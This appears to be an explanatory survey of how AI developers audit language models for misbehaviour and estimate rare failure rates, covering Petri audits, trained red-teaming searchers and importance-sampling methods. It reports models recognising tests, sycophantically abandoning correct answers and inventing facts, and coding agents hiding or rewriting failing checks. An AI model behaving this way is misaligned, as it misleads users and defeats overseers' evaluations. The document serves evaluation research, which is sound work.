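Anthropic says people wrote most of the seeds on its internal list. For the public set, it says its team brainstorms ideas from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. The team drafts seeds and tries them on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily. It drops drafts that look redundant or unlikely to reveal much, then reads transcripts and revises the rest. Outsiders can also contribute seeds.

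A list made this way leans towards what safety researchers already worry about. Researchers probably wouldn't have written a seed for calculator hacking before OpenAI had seen it. Trying out drafts on older models may also distort comparisons over time. If the team keeps a seed because an old model failed on it, some of those failures will have been flukes or quirks of that model, and a newer model can look better just because it doesn't repeat them. Nobody has reported how large this effect is.

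The average scores also depend on the mix of seeds. A model that deceives someone half the time when it has the chance would do so in 2.8% of sessions if 10 of 181 seeds offered that chance. Adding 20 more seeds of that kind would raise the figure to 7.5%, though the model hadn't changed. Anthropic calls the mix largely arbitrary and recommends using the scores to compare models.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published a list of the audit's likely blind spots:

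- The scenarios do not follow the distribution of real use.
- Flaws in the simulated computers can give the test away.
- Few sessions are very long, though a model may take many turns to talk round.
- The auditor plays any other AI agents, which may not behave as real ones would.
- Most sessions are in English.
- The audit rarely looks for subtle misbehaviour after a user has got past a model's safeguards.
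- Too few tasks are impossible to complete within the rules.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has since widened its testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The list of weaknesses omits that Claude Mythos 5 both judged Mythos 5.1 and helped audit it, alongside a variant trained to help with anything. If Claude models tend to overlook some kind of failure, the auditor may not look for it and the judge may not notice it. The public Petri comparison, which uses models from several companies, is better protected against this.

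Making scenarios more realistic can also make opportunities to misbehave harder for models to notice. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many seeds and added a classifier that prompts the auditor to redo implausible moves. These changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. They also made several models less likely to take drastic action on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the opportunities to misbehave now came later and were surrounded by mundane material, and that some models missed them. A lower score after such a change could therefore mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

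Test awareness is still common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a clean audit transcript could come from a model that behaves well or from one that recognised the test.

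### Training a model to search

Petri's auditor adapts during a session but starts from the same seeds for every target model. Researchers can also train the searching model, rewarding it each time the target model misbehaves. Transluce calls such searchers investigator agents, and in 2025 it used this kind of training to produce single messages that set off strange or harmful behaviour. In one case, the target model encouraged users to harm themselves. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that behaviours found this way depend on the exact wording of the message, which makes them less likely to come up in real use.

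*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) extended the approach to longer exchanges and compared it with simpler approaches. In the first of three tasks, the searcher had to make the target model abandon a correct answer. In the second, it had to make the model forget a preference the user had stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction. In the third, it had to get the model to write harmful text that it should refuse to write.

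The simplest methods used fixed test cases from existing benchmarks, or asked a model not trained for the task to write new ones. Another method trained a searcher on 140,000 recorded conversations to work backwards from a reply to the message that might have caused it. The last method let the searcher practise on the target model, writing either one message or two. The searchers had 4 billion parameters, and the targets had between 7 billion and 32 billion. The table shows the published success rates, averaged over five target models.

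| Method | Abandons a correct answer | Forgets a preference | Writes harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark cases | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Untrained model | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Trained on recorded conversations | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Practised on the target, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Practised on the target, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

Training the searcher made a very large difference on the first and last tasks. Four of the five models almost never failed the first task's fixed cases, which dated from February 2024, but the trained searcher could still get models to give in to false corrections. An evaluator who relied on the old cases would have wrongly concluded that newer models no longer had this weakness.

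The results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Huang and colleagues report success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% for their method, which match the average only if one takes whichever version did better against each target model. They also write that fixed cases find few or no failures, but on the memory task fixed cases did better on average than either trained searcher. The searchers did better only against the two largest models, where one of the 20 fixed cases still worked.

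In one successful conversation, the searcher, playing the user, asks who won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open. The target model, Qwen3-8B, correctly answers Novak Djokovic and stands by this when the searcher claims that three sources disagree. The searcher then insists that the official tour website names Alexander Zverev. The model apologises, says that Zverev won, and invents a score.

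A search can have a high success rate even if it finds only one pattern that works. On this task the searcher settled on one opening, a claim that the model had just said something wrong, and it worked 51.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that these searchers tend to converge on the pattern that works best. Training separate searchers on different examples produced more variety, though some of their patterns rarely worked. The searcher trained on recorded conversations also wrote more varied messages, but they succeeded far less often. An evaluator who wants to know how many different things can go wrong may learn more from a second pattern that works 5% of the time than from another thousand uses of the first.

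### Are the failures cherry-picked?

The tennis conversation is believable, since people do insist on things that are wrong. But the searcher needed thousands of practice queries to learn to produce it, and a sceptic can say that anyone who tries for long enough will make a model look bad. Roger (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, takes this objection seriously in the proposal *Project*, and argues that jailbreaks, inputs built to defeat a model's safeguards, are basically useless for understanding how models fail with well-meaning users. Handmade scenarios that resemble real situations are more relevant, but people argue endlessly about whether they are cherry-picked. Without an agreed test, nobody can tell which search method is better or hold a fair competition.

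An input can look realistic even if ordinary users would almost never produce it. Roger's example is a log from an agent's work in which every event has a timestamp exact to the millisecond. A log with 20 timestamps, each with 1,000 possible values for its milliseconds, has 10⁶⁰ versions, all of which look equally ordinary. If a few of them trigger terrible behaviour, a searcher could pick one out and no reader would notice anything odd, but a real user would have essentially no chance of producing those exact numbers.

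Another method, rejecting any input that a language model rates below some probability threshold, fails on the same log. Each version of the log has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰ even when it comes from a real user, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the rigged log would exclude all the genuine ones too. Short prompts have the same problem. Roger looked at AdvBench, a well-known list of brief harmful requests, and found that a language model shown a few of them gave another one a probability of around 1 in a billion. A typical request can be that improbable because there are so many ways to word a request. An evaluator therefore can't use its probability to judge whether something equally bad would turn up among a million users.

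Roger's answer is to limit how much choice the searcher has. First, train a *user simulator* to write what well-meaning users write. Given a number, the simulator produces an input, and the same number always produces the same input. If the developer expects n inputs in deployment, the searcher may use only

SIM(1), SIM(2), …, SIM(n)

and a failure counts only if one of these inputs causes it. If a share p of ordinary inputs triggers the failure, the chance that at least one of the n does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and this is also the chance that real users will run into it. Suppose n is 10 million. A failure that one input in a million triggers is almost certain to be in the permitted set. For one input in a billion the chance is about 1%. The rigged log almost certainly isn't in the set, because the simulator picks its timestamps without regard to what they do.

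Running the target model on every permitted input would take as much compute as the deployment itself. Roger therefore suggests letting the searcher build an input in pieces. If n is a million, the simulator could write 1,000 openings, and the searcher could choose the most promising one and try 1,000 continuations of it. The searcher then reads only about 2,000 pieces of text, although a million combinations are possible. Roger expects people to be better than language models at spotting promising openings, and proposes a contest to find the least cherry-picked inputs that cause bad behaviour.

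This simple split can miss failures that depend on the opening alone. If one opening in 100,000 triggers the failure, a million users would encounter it about ten times, but a set of 1,000 openings has a 1% chance of containing such an opening. Roger's full version lets the searcher choose where to switch from one number to the next and counts every switch against the searcher's allowance, so the searcher could use the whole allowance on the opening.

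The bigger difficulty is the simulator. Roger assumes that it imitates users perfectly, and calls this somewhat unrealistic but probably fine. That seems optimistic for a search, because searchers will look among rare inputs, where a simulator has the least data, and a good searcher may exploit the simulator's mistakes. Accurate imitation is even harder in long agent sessions, because the simulator must also imitate files and tool results. The criterion also deliberately ignores malicious users, so a developer worried about misuse needs a different one. Roger proposes a design but reports no trial of it.

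Petri has no equivalent test. Its optional realism filter, which is off by default, scores how plausible the auditor's behaviour looks, which is the standard Roger rejects. The filter is meant to keep the target model from noticing a test, and for that a scenario only has to look real. To show that users will meet a failure, the scenario also has to be one they would produce. Users would probably produce the scenario with the impatient billing developer, given how often developers push back in real coding sessions, but probably not the one with the company that dumps clean water into the ocean.

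### Searching for kinds of query

AdvBench shows that almost any exact wording is improbable, so it makes sense to search for a class of inputs that people might word in many different ways. Rahn and colleagues do this with *abstractive red-teaming*, which looks for categories of query described in plain language, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. If many different queries in a category lead to bad answers, the failure doesn't depend on one exact wording.

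One model proposes categories, and another writes realistic queries that fit them. The researchers trained both on public collections of real queries, including WildChat. The target model answers the queries, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks a given principle, such as not being sexist. The average rating becomes the category's score. A filter gives a very low score to queries that openly ask for bad behaviour, because an offensive answer to a request for offensive material is unsurprising.

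The researchers built two algorithms on this. *Category-Level RL* uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories, so it gradually proposes categories whose queries draw worse answers. It doesn't train the model that writes the queries, which keeps them natural and varied. *Query-Category Iteration* skips this training and keeps a pool of the queries that have produced the worst answers so far. A strong language model describes what these queries have in common. The algorithm then tries queries from random categories and from looser versions of the new description, adds those with the worst answers to the pool, and repeats. Dropping parts of the description helps to show which features matter.

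Rahn and colleagues tested seven models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.1, against 12 principles adapted from the document that sets out how Claude should behave. For comparison, they picked categories at random, in proportion to how often they occur in natural queries. This baseline resembles a simulated deployment. With the same number of queries, both algorithms found categories where the models behaved worse than in those found by random picking, in every setting they tested. Query-Category Iteration usually found such categories sooner, especially when the researchers allowed few queries.

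Some of the categories are surprising. Claude Sonnet 4 offered "Nag Theory" and "Guilt Craft" when asked for funny names for women's courses. GPT-4.1-Mini included an improvised blade and a homemade lockpick when asked for a list of useful items for surviving prison. But not every query in a category produces a bad response. In one published prison example, the model recommended mental resilience and trustworthy friends.

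Llama-3.1-8B was far more likely to claim that AI will rule humanity when a query about the future of technology was in Chinese and also asked for an ordered list. An evaluator who tested Chinese queries in general, or lists in general, could easily have missed this, because the effect depended on the combination of language, format and topic. Rahn and colleagues suspect that models pick up accidental links, such as between a format and a tone, when they are trained on separate collections of examples.

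Whether users will meet such a failure depends on how often they send that kind of query, which the category's score doesn't measure. Suppose a category makes up one query in 100,000 and 30% of the answers break the principle. In a deployment of 100 million queries, about 300 will get a bad answer. An evaluator drawing queries at random would need about a million of them for a 95% chance of seeing even one bad answer, so the search saves a lot of work. But each feature added to a category's description, such as the four in the Chinese category, makes the category rarer, and an algorithm that rewards only the average score favors adding any feature that raises it.

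This approach answers the cherry-picking objection better than single prompts do, at least for chat. Its weak point is again the model of what users write, which comes partly from WildChat traffic that ended in 2024. The published search also covers only one query and one reply at a time, so it would miss an agent that hides failing checks after 40 messages.

### Do searches and ordinary chats rank models the same way?

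Sheahan and Carroll found that models ranked almost the same in everyday chats as they did on Petri, which would be surprising if searches found only artificial failures. They collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply it classified as misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973, where 1 means identical. The rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs, and moving one model two places would make them identical.

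Sheahan and Carroll found this surprising, since most of the WildChat conversations are short and mundane while Petri's scenarios are elaborate and often high-stakes. They offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. The first is that a model's behavior in ordinary chats may reflect its safety more broadly, and so also predict how it behaves under temptation. Outsiders could then learn a lot from cheap tests. The second, more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, following instructions badly or agreeing to too much. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and we would learn little from their agreement about rare, serious failures.

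The more cautious explanation seems more likely because Petri's judge rates every transcript on every dimension. A common fault can therefore lower many of the ratings in a model's average, while a rare failure may appear in only a few scenarios. Release dates could also explain some of the agreement. Newer models scored better on both tests, and two rankings that roughly follow release date will look similar whatever the tests measure.

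There are smaller doubts about the data. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names in the Petri chart from release dates, and an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the WildChat ranking with a different judge, o3, changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

A ranking of averages also can't show whether a particular finding is real. A model could hide failing checks in one of every twenty sessions like the billing developer's and still keep its place in both rankings, because such sessions are rare in WildChat and at most a handful of Petri's seeds would resemble them.

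## Can tests aimed at rare failures still yield a deployment rate?

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulated deployment of one million. Evaluators would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about a billion to measure its rate with a standard error of 10%. Williams and colleagues accept this limit and still consider tests built to provoke failures crucial for rare, severe risks. But the raw failure rate in such a test can't predict the rate in deployment, because evaluators chose contexts where they expected failures.

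Engineers estimate how often structures collapse, and financial analysts how often markets crash, by simulating these rare events far more often than they really happen and then correcting for the oversampling. Evaluators can do the same with language models. The corrected rate is often accurate for the failures that the tests reached, but it can badly understate the total rate if the tests missed some.

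### Rare contexts and rare replies

A failure can be rare because its context is rare, or because the model seldom gives the bad reply even in a context that allows it. Prevalence depends on both, because it is the sum of each context's share of use multiplied by the failure rate in that context. These three invented failures each happen once in 10 million replies.

| Where the failure can happen | Share of use | Failure rate there |
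|---|---|---|
| One unusual context | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 |
| A fairly unusual kind of session | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Anywhere | all | 1 in 10 million |

If a failure occurs only in one unusual context, evaluators spend nearly all their effort finding that context. Once they have it, 30 runs give a 96% chance of seeing the failure. If the failure can happen in any context, they must either sample an enormous number of replies or make bad replies more common.

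A test with one reply per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 openly harmful requests to five small open models, with no tricks to get past their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. When it replied 10,000 times to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The full experiment took more than 3 million replies per model.

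### Weighting contexts by their share of use

Suppose evaluators deliberately test some groups of contexts more than their share of use would justify. Let w be a group's share of real use, t its share of the test, and p the failure rate inside it. Multiplying and dividing each term of the prevalence formula by t changes nothing:

prevalence = Σ w × p = Σ t × (w/t) × p

The right-hand side is an average over the test in which each failure counts as w/t instead of 1. This weight is the context's share of real use divided by its share of the test. To estimate prevalence, evaluators add the weights of the failed tests and divide by the total number of tests. This method is called *importance sampling*.

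Suppose long coding sessions with an impatient user and failing checks make up 0.1% of use, but evaluators devote 5,000 of their 10,000 tests to them.

| | Searched group | All other use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each test | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failures in 5,000 tests | 50 | 0 |
| Estimated contribution, per 100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit, per 100,000 | about 1.3 | about 60 |

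The raw failure rate in this test is 500 per 100,000, but the weighted estimate is 1 per 100,000. The searched group's contribution to that estimate is known fairly well because it is based on 50 failures. The other 5,000 tests, which cover the remainder of use, produced no failures, but by the 3/n rule the rate there could still be as high as 60 per 100,000. The true prevalence could therefore be many times the estimate, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the remainder. A single failure there would have raised the estimate from 1 to 21 per 100,000. Evaluators would need 300,000 tests of the remainder without a failure to lower its upper limit to 1 per 100,000.

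If evaluators had instead drawn the 10,000 tests in proportion to use, only about ten would have come from the dangerous group, and the chance of seeing any failure there would have been 10%. But if all 10,000 had shown no failures, the upper limit on overall prevalence would have been 30 per 100,000, half the limit from the targeted test.

A search for failures is better at establishing a minimum rate than a maximum. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate such a minimum for replies to a single prompt. Their algorithm looks for harmful replies, calculates the exact probability that the model would write each one, and adds up the probabilities. Any harmful replies it missed would only increase the total, so the sum is a guaranteed minimum as long as the judge is right about what counts as harmful. This method can't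 provide a maximum, however good the search is.

Importance sampling over contexts also requires knowing what share of real use each context makes up. If the impatient-user group actually makes up 0.5% of sessions, its contribution is 5 per 100,000 instead of 1. A developer could estimate that share from logs. But Anthropic's whistleblowing scenarios can't be weighted and added to the sum, because nobody knows how often, for example, a company dumps clean water into the ocean while an AI agent has access to its email. The sum also leaves out any kind of context that the test had no chance of including, and reweighting the results won't reveal the omission.

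Early evidence suggests that the method works when the distribution of inputs is known exactly. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes experiments on tiny models with one to four layers. The researchers estimated how often random strings of text would make a model choose one particular next token (a word or piece of a word). The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling beat the alternative, which fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to its extremes.

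ARC also gives a case where importance sampling fails. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input, finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy if the output is treated as random. A search would also fail on a model that misbehaves only after a secret password, because finding the password would be practically impossible.

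### Forecasting from the worst queries

If a test contains no failures, evaluators have none to reweight, but they can still measure how close each query came to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the bad behaviour. They fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

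The line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, such as the worst flood in a century. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly what the worst of n queries will have. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d ln n

where c and d are constants estimated from the test. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. The factor is then 8/10, or 0.8, and the other rows follow. (The method fits its line to ten points, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.)

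| Number of queries | −ln Q | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The chance of getting at least one bad reply across all queries matters as well as the risk from the worst query. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, this chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues forecast it too, and found that it can be high even when no single query is very likely to elicit a bad reply.

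The main experiments used generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 test queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. In a wider set of worst-query forecasts, some from only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error in that set was about fifty-fold, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst.

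Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence, such as a particular statement of how to make a gas, because a single run of the model can calculate it. But real instructions can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, with an average error of 17 percentage points in the worst query's elicitation probability.

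The forecast probability is for new queries from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that distribution, though they note that attackers may adapt and users may put a model to new uses. Even if the distribution stays the same, the forecast can fail if the most dangerous queries are unlike the rest. Suppose one query in 10,000 comes from a product with a broken tool, and half the replies to those queries are bad. A deployment of 90,000 queries would include about nine of them, but a test of 900 would have a 91% chance of including none, in which case the ten worst queries in the test would provide no evidence of them.

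The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think the method could reach billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That looks too confident, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with the size of the extrapolation.

### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

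Weighting can also make rare replies easier to study. Angell and colleagues draw replies from a less safe variant of the model, in which harmful replies are more common. Each harmful reply then gets the weight

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the variant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so evaluators can calculate how likely the variant and the original each are to write a given reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the variant writes a certain harmful reply once in 100 times and the original would write it once in a million, each time the variant writes it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

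Estimates from 1,000 of the variant's replies generally agreed with those from 10,000 of the original's. Angell and colleagues estimate that using the variant reduces the number of replies needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They got similar results for flattery and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. But 10,000 replies from the original are too few to reliably check estimates of rates much below 1 in 10,000, where evaluators most need help.

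The estimate applies to one exact query, and rewording the query can change it enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 in a trillion. When the request asked for ways to "belittle" someone instead, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times higher. If users chose equally among the original and its 25 rewordings, the average chance would be at least 58 in a million, so the estimate for the original wording would be far too low to use as a forecast.

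Evaluators can deal with this by estimating the probability for many queries and studying how the results are distributed. Angell and colleagues did this with their 7,725 rewordings, and estimates from a random 30% forecast the worst cases among the other 70% well. This result covers both kinds of rarity, but only for rewordings of the same list of harmful requests.

The method can also be badly wrong if the variant fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the coding agent hides failing checks in two ways. In 1 run per million it switches them off, and in 9 runs per million it rewrites them so that they always pass, for a true rate of 10 per million. The less safe variant switches them off in one run in ten but rewrites them only once in a million runs.

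An evaluator who runs the variant 1,000 times will almost certainly see no rewritten checks and will estimate a rate of about 1 per million. About one evaluator in a thousand will see a rewritten check, and its weight of 9 will push that evaluator's estimate above 9,000 per million. The average over many evaluators is still the correct 10 per million, so the method is statistically unbiased. But nearly everyone who uses it will report a tenth of the true rate and be unable to tell from their data that the estimate is wrong.

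In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to build a better variant. They train a copy of the model to make the target event more common, while penalising it for moving away from the original. The penalty automatically strengthens when the weights become too uneven. The training can start without examples of the failure, but it needs a related signal to train on. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal might be the delete command alone.

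They tested the method on events as rare as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it reduced the computing needed by an average factor of more than 800, even after counting the computing used to train the copy. With 128 samples, 95% of the estimates for a typical event this rare were within a factor of about 15.

These impressive numbers come from tests of very simple events. Most of the tests asked how often one particular token would appear within at most 50 tokens of text from GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2, which are both old, small models. Yang and colleagues chose these events because their true probability can be calculated accurately, which is almost impossible for realistic failures this rare. When the event required three words in any order, the saving in computing fell to a factor of 11 at best. For a three-word event that happened about 3 times in 1,000, the method used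 about 60 times as much computing as plain sampling.

The probability again refers to replies to one fixed input. The method assumes that the training signal favours every important way of failing. This assumption is the most likely to be wrong, and the penalty can't restore a way of failing that the signal doesn't favour. Longer replies are also harder to handle because the weight of a reply is a product over its tokens. If the copy makes each token 10% more likely, the weights are off by a factor of about 117 after 50 tokens and by more than 10⁴¹ after 1,000. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the average reduction in computing fell from about 1,750-fold at 10 tokens to about 950-fold at 50. A coding agent may write many thousands of tokens.

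Evaluators can also use a less safe variant without importance weights. They blend its scores for each next token with the original model's, measure the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, and extend the trend to the original model. In 2026 researchers tried this with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on harmful requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. The failure rate fell in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale as the blend approached the original. The extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies and did better than importance sampling.

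The figure of 30 comes from scoring each method on how well it separated the requests that Qwen would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would not. A method could sort requests well and still get every rate wrong by the same factor. The estimate also covers replies to only one fixed request, and it assumes that the line stays straight all the way to the original model. If the original model rewrites checks but the variant switches them off, the trend will reflect the switching off and miss most of the original's failures.

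### Reaching severe failures in steps

Some methods work without a less safe variant by breaking one very rare event into several steps that are each fairly common. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use one such method, RARETRAP, to measure how often a prompt makes a model write far too much or repeat itself endlessly.

Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses passed 492 tokens. The method made small changes to the prompts behind those responses, kept only new prompts that also passed 492, and found that the longest tenth of this second set passed 1,022. The next step reached 2,243. In the last set, 23.3% of the responses reached the target of 6,000 tokens. The probability of a response that long is the product of the steps:

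0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

That is about 23 per 100,000, from 3,700 queries. Plain sampling with the same number of queries would find less than one such response on average. The method needs only the model's responses, so outsiders can use it on closed models. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, exceeded 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts.

But nobody sends prompts like these. RARETRAP builds each one by using random numbers to pick 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, "surrogate" model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Sonnet 4.6, which gives some idea of how odd they are. Changing the surrogate changes the prompts and therefore the measured rate. One NVIDIA model wrote too much on 54.5% of prompts built with one surrogate and on 0.93% of those built with another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often the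 behaviour occurs in deployment. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

Even under that distribution, the method needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Response length is ideal, because a response of 2,000 tokens is partway to 6,000. Hiding failing checks may not offer such a score, since a coding agent that reports them honestly may be no closer to hiding them than an agent with no failing checks. The small changes to prompts must also be able to reach all important kinds of failure. In four comparisons, the average estimates agreed with plain sampling, but Eshra and colleagues did not validate estimates of much smaller probabilities.

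The same idea works for a single reply as the model writes it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of replies partway through and group them by how likely they look to end badly. Openings that look likely to end badly get extra continuations, and ordinary ones get fewer. If an opening has a weight of 1/100 and the method makes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 1/1,000. Every word still comes from the original model, so the method doesn't rely on a variant that might fail in the wrong way. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluators group the openings, but if the groups are uninformative, the method may be no more efficient than plain sampling. It also covers only one fixed prompt.

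A third approach, used in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), starts from a complete reply. It keeps the prompt fixed, repeatedly proposes edits to the reply, and accepts or rejects each one to move the sample towards rare outcomes. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, which were appearances of particular words, it found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Small edits may never turn an ordinary reply into a failure that looks completely different.

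### Conversations and agents

None of these experiments measured a failure rate over a whole conversation or agent session. Jones and colleagues came closest to testing agents with multiple-choice questions about what a model would do. In one example from Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the model chooses between creating new policies, which counts as seeking power, and analysing existing ones. A model's choice on such a question may not match what it does with real tools.

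Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations but haven't tested it. A user simulator writes the user's messages, the less safe variant writes the replies, and the conversation's weight is the product of the weights of its replies. The user's messages cancel out because the simulator would write them with the same probability for either model. The outputs of simulated tools would cancel in the same way. But the resulting rate would apply only to the simulated users and tools, and the weights could become extremely uneven. If each reply in a 40-turn conversation has a weight of one half, the whole conversation has a weight of about one in a trillion.

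The blending method needs no such weights, so in principle evaluators could run a blended model through a complete agent task and record whether it failed. Nobody has yet shown that the trend stays straight over a long task, where one early mistake can affect every later step.

Safety guarantees also weaken as conversations get longer. If a model has at least a 99.9% chance of staying safe on each turn, multiplying those chances guarantees only a 96% chance of staying safe over 40 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this guarantee by dividing conversations into a few recurring modes and finding the worst route through them. The six models it tested were safer than the guaranteed minimum. But that minimum can be far below a model's actual safety, so it's a poor substitute for an estimate of the failure rate.

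For now, the most practical way to use the method with agents is probably to treat a recorded session as one long prompt. A developer could hold the billing session fixed up to message 40, use a less safe variant of the model to estimate the chance that the next reply hides the failing checks, and weight the result by how common such sessions are. If rewording a single sentence can change a failure rate by a factor of millions, the developer would need many different sessions from the same group to get a meaningful average. Outsiders could not use Angell and colleagues' version of the method on a closed model, because building the less safe variant requires access to the model's weights.

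## Which features of a context should define the groups to be tested?

Estimating how often an agent hides failing checks in "long sessions with an impatient user" makes sense only if those sessions share something that affects the agent. An evaluator could also sort sessions by weekday, or by whether the user says please. Evaluators have the resources to sort by only a few features, and a useful feature has to meet two conditions.

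The first requirement is that the model behaves differently across the feature's values. If an agent hides failures equally often every day, sorting tests by weekday gives seven groups with the same rate of hiding. Setting an upper limit of 1% on that rate for each group would take 2,100 tests with no hidden failures, while 300 would be enough for all seven days combined.

The second requirement is that an evaluator can tell which group a context belongs to before seeing the result. "Sessions in which the agent lost track of the task" doesn't meet this requirement, though such sessions would probably have a very high failure rate. Nobody can pick them out in advance, and a judge who knows that the agent failed will be more likely to say that it lost track.

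### Recording a feature before the reply

Evaluators should group conversations by features measured before the tested reply, because the reply can affect what follows. If they sort finished sessions by length and find more hidden failures in the long ones, the failures may have made those sessions longer, since the user has to come back, find the failure and get it fixed. Counting only the messages before the tested reply avoids this problem. Evaluators should also measure users' anger before that reply, because bad replies make users angry.

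| Feature | Known before the reply | Known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User type | skill and purpose shown so far | whether the user was satisfied |
| Emotional state | tone of the messages so far | anger at the reply |
| Language | language of the messages so far | language of the reply |
| System prompt | its text | whether the model obeyed it |
| Tools and permissions | names, descriptions, access rights | tools the agent used |
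| Autonomy | whether anyone will answer questions or approve actions | actions the agent took unasked |
| Stakes | what a mistake could damage | the damage |
| Conversation length | messages so far | final number of messages |
| Task length | time a skilled person would need | steps the agent took |

Stakes are probably the hardest feature to record, because the context may not reveal them. For example, a database called "test" can hold real customer records. User type is also hard to record, since a question about a drug dose could come from a nurse or a worried parent. A judge model can guess from the text, but it should not see the tested reply. A second judge should label some of the same contexts to show whether the guesses are consistent.

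A feature doesn't have to cause the behaviour to be useful for grouping. Tang and colleagues found that breaches of explicit instructions made up a larger share of complaints from command-line users than from users of code editors. Perhaps command-line users do harder work. The type of tool still predicts what goes wrong, but the prediction may fail once easier work moves to the command line. Evaluators can rely more on a feature if an experiment has changed only that feature.

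### Questions and claims

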